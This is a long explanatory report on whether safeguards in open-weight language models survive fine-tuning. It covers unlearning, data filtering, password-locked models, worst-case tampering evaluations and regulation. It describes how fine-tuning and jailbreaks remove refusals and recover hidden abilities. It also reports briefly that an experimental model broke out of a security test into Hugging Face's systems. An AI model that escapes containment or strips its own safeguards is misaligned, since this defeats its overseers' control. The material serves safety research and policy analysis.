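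The proof covers defences that raise curvature as far as the defender likes while keeping the model's output almost unchanged, though the researchers sometimes describe it too broadly, as ruling out every defence that works by slowing harmful training. TAR, RepNoise and the other earlier methods don't raise curvature in this way. The researchers found that the singular values of their weights were close to those of an ordinary Llama model. These methods failed in the experiments, but they seem to depend on surfaces that are flat for particular data, and the paper's appendix states that its framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

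### Safety, security and guarantees

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where someone is. They consider SpecDef useful for safety, for example to keep people from accidentally removing a model's refusals. For security, they expect it to deter only attackers with little skill or computing power, not a state that wants to develop weapons.

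Even the case for SpecDef on safety grounds is limited, because the method also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A company that trains a SpecDef model on its customer-service records won't accidentally weaken the model's refusals, but it also can't teach the model the company's style. The method suits a developer who wants people to run a model exactly as released. To suit everyone else, it would have to block only harmful training, which Rosati and colleagues suggest as future work.

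A guarantee against attackers would have to cover every version of the model that they can easily make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can give identical answers but learn at very different speeds. In one comparison, a small BERT model that had unlearned a task took 280 steps to relearn it, while a version that gave the same answers took 25. This was a single pair of runs, but it is enough to show that a model's learning speed can't be inferred from its answers. A guarantee would therefore have to limit the progress of the fastest attack within a stated set of methods and resources, including changes the attacker makes before training starts. It would also have to hold as the error surface changes during training, so measuring the model only at release is not enough.

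A defence that the theorem doesn't cover would need to rely on something other than raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at hardware that checks what software is running, and at forms of encryption that let people use a model without seeing all of its workings. Such measures would restrict what people can do with the weights, making the model less open than today's open-weight models. Tse and colleagues also see promise in mathematically verifiable security limits, but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a model as large as the leading ones.

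## Is missing knowledge harder to add than suppressed knowledge is to recover?

Missing knowledge is probably harder to add, but estimates of how much harder differ widely. A small change can be enough to make a model use knowledge it already has. If the model never learned a fact, adding it takes data, training and enough parameters to store it. Filtering pretraining data relies on this difference. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues later brought one of the same models up to their target score in about 126 steps.

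### What small changes draw out

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after turning a pretrained model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. They didn't define "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely, which made the hypothesis hard to test.

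Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated it in bits. They define the complexity of a task, C, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information that a model contains about the task is then

I = C without the model − C with the model

If the shortest program for a task is a million bits long without the model and 4,000 bits long with it, the model supplies 996,000 bits. A program that uses the model may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the measurements give only upper limits on its length with the model.

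Some of these limits are very low. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4. A program of about 500 bytes is too small to hold a French dictionary, so the French vocabulary must already have been in the model.

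Developers' post-training makes abilities even easier to reach. The pretrained SmolLM3, with three billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model, to get its best mathematics score. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to the score, partly because the post-training data included the training problems for this test.

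Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that reasoning kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, and that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to the first finding by arguing that complexity depends on the target score, because a short program may bring most of the improvement while the last few points take far more information. This doesn't address the second finding, but that finding shows only that post-training can add new knowledge. New knowledge could still be harder to add than suppressed knowledge is to recover.

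*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that changed only a model's output layer, which turns its final internal state into word scores. This was enough to make the model safer and less toxic, as the research on refusals would suggest, but it left a gap on mathematics and factual questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that other methods reached higher mathematics scores with shorter programs, so the gap may reflect the limits of the output layer.

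### Abilities behind a password

The clearest tests of recovery use models in which researchers have hidden an ability themselves, so they know it is there. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned "password-locked" models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

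A few good example answers were often enough to restore a locked ability in full. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those behind different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked without example answers, though less reliably. Fine-tuning had created the locks, so it is perhaps unsurprising that fine-tuning could remove them. But refusal training and most unlearning also fine-tune a model that already has the knowledge.

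*Distance Is Not Enough*, a study of unlearning from August 2026, reports that further training eventually restored the knowledge with every unlearning method it tested. The strongest attacks used the forgotten material itself, and indirect substitutes recovered far less. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a model trained on the forgotten facts may be relearning them rather than recovering them. Training on text that leaves out the facts avoids this problem. By that test, RepNoise and TAR had both left hazardous knowledge in the weights.

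### How many facts fit in an adapter?

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that a language model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models from scratch on invented facts, such as people's birthdays and employers, and measured how much the models retained. The models stored two bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and closer to one bit after 100 times. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured memorisation differently and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

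We can use these estimates to compare an adapter with a body of facts. The hazardous-biology collection that O'Brien and colleagues used contains 24,453 scientific papers. Suppose each paper contains 50 facts the model lacks, and each fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one of about a million possibilities. The collection then holds about 1.2 million new facts, or 24 million bits.

| What training adjusts | Parameters | Capacity in bits | Facts of 20 bits |
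|---|---|---|---|
| A 13-parameter adapter | 13 | 208 at most | 10 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 6 million | 300,000 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B | 24 million | 48 million | 2.4 million |

The first row is a strict limit for 16-bit numbers. The other rows assume two bits per parameter, which may not hold for adapters. Thirteen numbers can therefore improve a model's performance in mathematics by changing how it uses the knowledge it already has, but they are too few to store the contents of a new scientific field. An ordinary LoRA adapter is large enough, but an attacker still needs the data and enough training for the model to absorb it.

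### Filtering biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and example instructions. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed most of the text about hazardous biology from the data for the others.

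The first stage of filtering flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. On one test set, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. In the second stage, a small language model checked the flagged documents and let the harmless ones through.

The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later ones. The weak filter did the same for the web documents but used both stages for the later ones and removed 5.0% of them. Even using both stages on all the documents would have added less than 1% to the training compute.

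O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. A model can score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model doesn't see the options side by side, and a program checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

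| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering brought the score down to about chance when the options were hidden. The filtered models still did better than chance on multiple choice, either because they had learned some biology from the remaining text or because they could rule out unlikely options. The unfiltered model didn't know much to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on far more data, scored 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions.

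The team then fine-tuned the models on the papers, twice through, for about 300 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences, such as circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but quickly undid the circuit breakers. This is good evidence that filtering had kept much of the knowledge out, since training on text that doesn't contain the facts could only recover them if the models had already learned them.

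Filtering offered no protection when the facts were in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breakers made the models worse at using the summary, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such documents may not need the model much. But a model can help someone understand a paper they have found, and agents that search the web can also find the papers.

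The team also trained the filtered models on papers containing false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The false papers may have familiarised the models with the vocabulary or helped them exploit weaknesses in the questions.

Even an attack of 10,000 steps needs only modest computing, about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to cost more than the computing. The WMDP questions and papers, fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to assemble, although only one attacker would have to pay.

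### 10,000 steps or 126?

Rosati and colleagues tested the strongly filtered model differently, by training it on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and scoring it on the other 255. It started at 40.8%. At the highest learning rate they tried, it passed the 60% target after an average of 126 steps, ending at 61.8%. Those steps covered about 750 questions, less than one pass through the training set. At a lower rate, it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

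The two studies trained the model on different material. Scientific papers supply facts but give a model little practice in answering exam questions. Training on questions from the same exam supplies some of the facts and also teaches the model how the exam works. Rosati and colleagues' test also included the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had removed because models could guess the answers from the options.

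O'Brien and colleagues' own scores give an idea of how much those questions could matter. On the full test, the strongly filtered model got 49.1% of the guessable questions right and 34.7% of the rest. If training had taught it to answer every guessable question, which make up 32% of the test, and nothing else, its overall score would have been

0.32 × 100% + 0.68 × 34.7% ≈ 56%

Shortcuts could therefore account for as much as 15 points of the 21-point rise. They can't easily account for all of it, so the model probably learned some biology or became better at reasoning with what it already knew. General exam practice doesn't fully explain the rise either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, its score on the harder biology questions rose by only two points.

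The learning rate also matters here. O'Brien and colleagues used a single rate, between the rate at which Rosati and colleagues' attack succeeded and the rate at which it failed. Testing a wider range of rates might have weakened the 10,000-step result.

The filtered model still took longer to reach the target than every unlearned or tamper-resistant model in the comparison except those with SpecDef. But the unlearned and tamper-resistant models were Llama models, which are more capable than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

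### Knowing nothing and learning fast

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues compared the filtered model with its unfiltered twin. They trained both for 293 steps on questions from the biology test. They also repeated the training after altering the weights in a way that changes how fast a model learns but not its answers. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, in per cent.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
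|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

The alteration required no new data or extra training, yet it closed more than half of the gap on new questions. The paper concludes that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the model's weights happened to be arranged. The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. A six-point gap remained on new questions, though with only three runs it could be due to chance. Only the filtered model was given the faster arrangement, whereas an attacker could try to speed up both models. The experiment also didn't repeat the long training on scientific papers. Elsewhere the paper limits its conclusion to these runs and accepts that filtering can be useful.

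Its theoretical argument is more secure. Take a model with one weight, a, which answers ax to the input x. The input is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x. At a = 0 the model always answers 0, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves a from 0 to 1, which makes every answer correct.

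The model learned so fast because the input already contained what it needed. Similarly, a language model that has never read about a dangerous virus may already know a lot of ordinary virology, which would leave it little to learn. Leaving documents out of the training data guarantees only that the model didn't learn from them.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that classifies whole documents also misses short unwanted passages in otherwise harmless ones. GPT-2 picked up some French this way, from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

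One version of the token filtering let the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them, and another replaced them with a blank marker. With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computation.

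The advantage shrank once someone trained the models on medical papers. Rathi and Radford measured how much text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, using the best learning rate for each. The model trained with blanks needed 13 times as much text as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU. The model trained with document filtering, the method in *Deep Ignorance*, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. Medicine is a much broader subject than hazardous virology, and the models were smaller, so the tests aren't equivalent. But the result suggests the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to other subjects.

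*DETER* (2026) describes a pretraining method that filters out text about a subject and also actively suppresses the subject. In models with up to a billion parameters, this made the subject harder to add later than filtering alone or unlearning did. The result is early and limited to small models, and the method, published in November, is too new for outside researchers to have tested it thoroughly.

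### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who has already trained a model. Distillation is another way to produce a model without certain knowledge. A new model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned a subject, the student mostly copies its other abilities.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues showed that when a student model is trained to imitate a teacher without the unwanted knowledge, the student's starting weights affect how easily it can be taught that knowledge afterwards. They first trained a student that already had the knowledge to imitate a teacher that had never had it. The student's behaviour changed, but a little fine-tuning soon brought the knowledge back. Students that started from random weights were much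 harder to retrain. The first student's weights still contained the old knowledge, whereas a new student learns only what shows in the teacher's outputs.

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly scrambled with noise. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model withstood retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% of the computation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps. Rosati and colleagues' argument also applies to distillation, since a student that knows nothing about a subject may still learn it quickly.

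### Stable Diffusion 2

Before releasing the image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, Stability AI used an automatic detector to remove explicit pictures from its training data. In the tests of ESD, this version still produced about half as many pictures with exposed body parts as version 1.4. The filter probably caused much of the drop, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

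The detector had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew people badly. Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1, released the following month. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which anyone could still download, and kept making adapters for it, so they had no need to put the missing material back into the newer model.

Explicit pictures are also much easier to collect than expert knowledge of dangerous viruses, so the data shortage that might slow an attacker in biology hardly exists here. People fine-tuned the video model Wan to produce explicit videos despite a similar filter.

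### Which harms filtering can address

Filtering works best against harms that depend on precise, specialist knowledge found in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish such knowledge from propensities, such as being abusive or willing to help with a crime. They tested this distinction on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Pratyush Maini and colleagues, one of which had been trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and was much easier to mislead with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

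A model doesn't seem to need knowledge of a specialist subject to refuse questions about it properly, although some earlier researchers suspected that a model must know about harmful material to do so. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model whose training text had blanks in place of medical words refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and seldom refused anything else. It only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

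Insults, by contrast, consist mostly of familiar words. A model can learn persuasion, flattery and a threatening tone from advertisements, speeches, novels and letters to the editor, and a filter that removed all of these would leave it unable to write well about anything.

Many harmful pictures likewise combine harmless parts. A fake photograph of a politician under arrest needs a face, some police uniforms and a street. A model can draw the arrest without having seen a picture of it, so a filter on the training data may have nothing to remove. If the developer left out one of the parts altogether, the model would draw many ordinary scenes badly, as Stable Diffusion 2.0 did with people.

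## How are release decisions made when safeguards can be removed?

A developer can base the release decision on what its model could do with the safeguards removed, since an attacker would use that version. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before releasing it in August 2025. The law leaves most of the decision to developers, and many of its rules don't apply to people who modify a model after its release.

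### Testing the worst version of a model

Developers had often estimated the danger of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this tests only the version the developer releases. Their team at OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

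The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero and only slightly reduced its abilities. The team also trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles with access to a computer terminal.

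The training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. Its score rose above that of human experts on one set of written questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. The two models scored about the same in tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

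The cybersecurity training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, but by small margins, and on most tests another open model came close to gpt-oss as released. They concluded that the release would add little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. Because they fine-tuned only gpt-oss, fine-tuned versions of the other models would probably be more dangerous than the versions they tested, which would make the added risk even smaller.

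The study could also have missed some of the danger because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and the team did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. That filter may not have mattered much, since it only about halved several of the biology datasets, and gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without this reduction. Testing before release also can't cover tools developed later. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. People can keep improving that software for years after the weights are public.

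### Tampering as a test of hidden abilities

Tampering can also reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses. Testing with prompts shows only that a model can behave at least as badly as its worst answer so far, and another prompt might draw out a worse one. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare tampering to testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry. If a model stays safe when a tester can change its weights, it should also stay safe when a user can change only the prompt.

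They used eight methods to make 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology to different degrees, and added a published TAR model. They attacked all 65 with five ways of finding prompts and six kinds of tampering. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the ordinary model and the best version from each of four unlearning methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
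|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that circuit breakers had removed the knowledge, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but the model again became less fluent.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, unseen by the people running the other attacks, on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. On the ordinary Llama model, a prompt attack scored four points higher than any tampering. The biology experiments covered only one model, with eight billion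 parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### The safety gap

A developer may also want to know how much of a model's apparent safety depends on its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this by multiplying two scores:

effective dangerous ability = accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

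The safety gap is the increase in this number after someone removes the safeguards. The team at the safety organisation FAR.AI measured it in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed these scores. Most of the original Llama models complied with under 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

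If the smallest and largest models both went from 4% to 95%, their scores would change as follows:

```
smallest:  0.55 × 0.04 = 0.02  →  0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52    gap 0.50
largest:   0.85 × 0.04 = 0.03  →  0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81    gap 0.77
```

The gap widens with model size largely because refusals keep the safeguarded model's score near zero at every size, so the gap almost equals the stripped model's ability. With its safeguards in place, a large model looks about as safe as a small one, and testing only that version misses the difference that matters most to the release decision. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

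The score is rough. A model with no knowledge of biology would still get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so at 95% compliance it would score 0.24. Accuracy is also measured on harmless questions and compliance on dangerous requests, so a model might score well on accuracy and still give useless answers to the dangerous requests.

### What does one more open model add?

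Releasing a dangerous model may add little risk if people can already get a similar one. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a release and the risk without it, and the case for open models depends largely on distinguishing marginal risk from total risk.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. He told Hall that malicious users would get comparable models elsewhere, and he questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Releasing weights also has benefits that a closed service can't fully match. According to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users of open weights can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Some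 safety research also needs access to the weights, including some of the institute's own.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

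Comparing a new model with those already available has a weakness, because every release changes the baseline. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker one percentage point more likely to succeed than the best open model before it. After 20 releases the increase is 20 points, though each developer could truthfully say its own model added only one. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. A developer catching up with existing open models can use marginal risk to justify a release more easily than one whose model would be the most capable open model.

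The answer also depends on what an attacker would otherwise use. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which it treated as the most someone could get by jailbreaking the public o3. If the safeguards on closed models work well, attackers get much less than that, and an open model with its safeguards removed adds more than the comparison suggests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. More elaborate attacks might have done better.

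Price also matters. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a weaker model, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus, and some attacks need to succeed only once.

### How much are a few months worth?

One argument against releasing a model is that the developer can never withdraw it, whereas a decision to hold it back can be reversed the next day. As long as open models trail closed ones, waiting also lets defenders use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

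The lead of four to seven months in cybersecurity comes from AISI's tests of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but only the previous November's Opus 4.5 on long attacks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compared the model's hacking skills with those of Opus 4.6. It rated GLM-5.2 equal in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

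Tests of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, seemed to show that the most serious abilities were still out of reach. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the attack once in ten attempts. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the browser results are a sign that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat.

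That reassurance didn't last long. GLM-5.2 scored 24% overall on the same browser test, and Kimi K3 scored 32%. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own test, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview first did about five months earlier. Open models were still behind the best closed ones, but they had reached the level that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

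Anthropic had used those months to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This is good evidence that a delay can be useful. It doesn't show that five months were enough, since finding a flaw is quicker than getting every user to install the fix. The delay also doesn't help a small company outside this group, which may have to wait until attackers have the same open model before it can check its own systems.

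The strength of both arguments therefore depends on the harm. A few months can help in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software in that time. They help much less against fake sexual images, because no similar repair would protect the people in the photographs.

### Rules for developers and for those who modify models

The European Union's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting how the model was made. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

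A typical adapter comes nowhere near that. Training computation is roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that someone trains an adapter on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times through:

```
original model:  6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion  =  7.2 × 10²³ operations
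one third:                                       2.4 × 10²³
adapter:         6 × 8 billion × 30 million   =  1.4 × 10¹⁸
```

Training the adapter took about 170,000 times less computation than the threshold. The true amount is even lower, because LoRA skips some of the calculations that full training needs. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead, which for ordinary general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ operations. The adapter's training is still about 23,000 times below that.

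Even the attacker in OpenAI's study might fall below the threshold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of chip time, a third of which is 700,000 hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, a million dollars would buy only 500,000. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small businesses the paperwork required of a model developer, but the amount of computation is a poor indicator of whether a modification removed a safeguard.

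The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, deals with tampering more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, though Meta declined to. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough for the way they plan to release the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. No published method has reliably kept a capable model's refusals intact under determined fine-tuning, as TamperBench's results illustrate. A signatory that wants to release such a model openly would therefore find it hard to rely on refusals, and would need to show that the model is acceptable without them. The code also lists delaying the release of weights as a possible safeguard.

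Britain has focused on what a tool is designed to do. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse images, with a prison sentence of up to five years. The offence can cover a tool of any size, including an adapter of a few megabytes. It doesn't cover a general image model just because someone else could misuse it, since the developer didn't design it for that purpose. Prosecutors also have to find the person responsible, which is difficult when uploaders are anonymous or live abroad.

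Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and an Illinois law adds independent audits from 2028. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't cover hobbyists who share adapters or smaller companies that release very capable models. None of the three laws requires safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

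In Washington, much of the debate is about where open models come from. In November 2026, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They warn that American companies are coming to depend on these models, and that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also note that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

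The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and introducing an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a list could help a buyer notice that a product contains a modified model. The chairs also want the United States to build its own open-weight models, and a bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote them. But people can fine-tune an American model as easily as a Chinese one, so replacing one with the other would not make safeguards harder to remove.

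### Hosted and staged release

A developer that hosts its model can let customers fine-tune it without giving up control, but the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed that the developer then has to check their data and test the result. Anthropic restricts access further for Mythos, which lacks some of the safeguards of its public models, by offering it only to vetted organisations. Vetting excludes some people, and Foerster told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence.

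In a staged release, the developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay was short, as the modified version that Hugging Face took down in early October had appeared within two months of the announcement.

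Delaying a release helps only if people use the time to test the model, warn those at risk and repair what they can. The developer should also test the weights without the hosted service's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that those safeguards won't protect copies that run elsewhere.

### Duties on platforms

Model-sharing sites have enforced their rules inconsistently, and laws on harmful content don't always cover model files. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. But an adapter that can make thousands of such images is not an image, so the person shown in them may have no equivalent right to have the adapter removed.

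Legally requiring sites to check files before publishing them would address the problem more directly. Sites could start with adapters whose names, sample pictures or trigger words indicate a banned use. However, uploaders would respond by hiding the purpose, and a small site might not be able to afford to test every file.

### Defences at the point of harm

Some safeguards are outside the model, so they work whichever model an attacker has used, and fine-tuning can't remove them. For example, someone who wants to make a virus from a digital design usually needs DNA, which many people order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

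Screening has weaknesses too. It is voluntary in many countries, so a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't do it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers also reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, but the updated programs still missed about 3% of the sequences judged most likely to work. Unlike a safeguard in a published model, screening software can be repaired for everyone who uses it.

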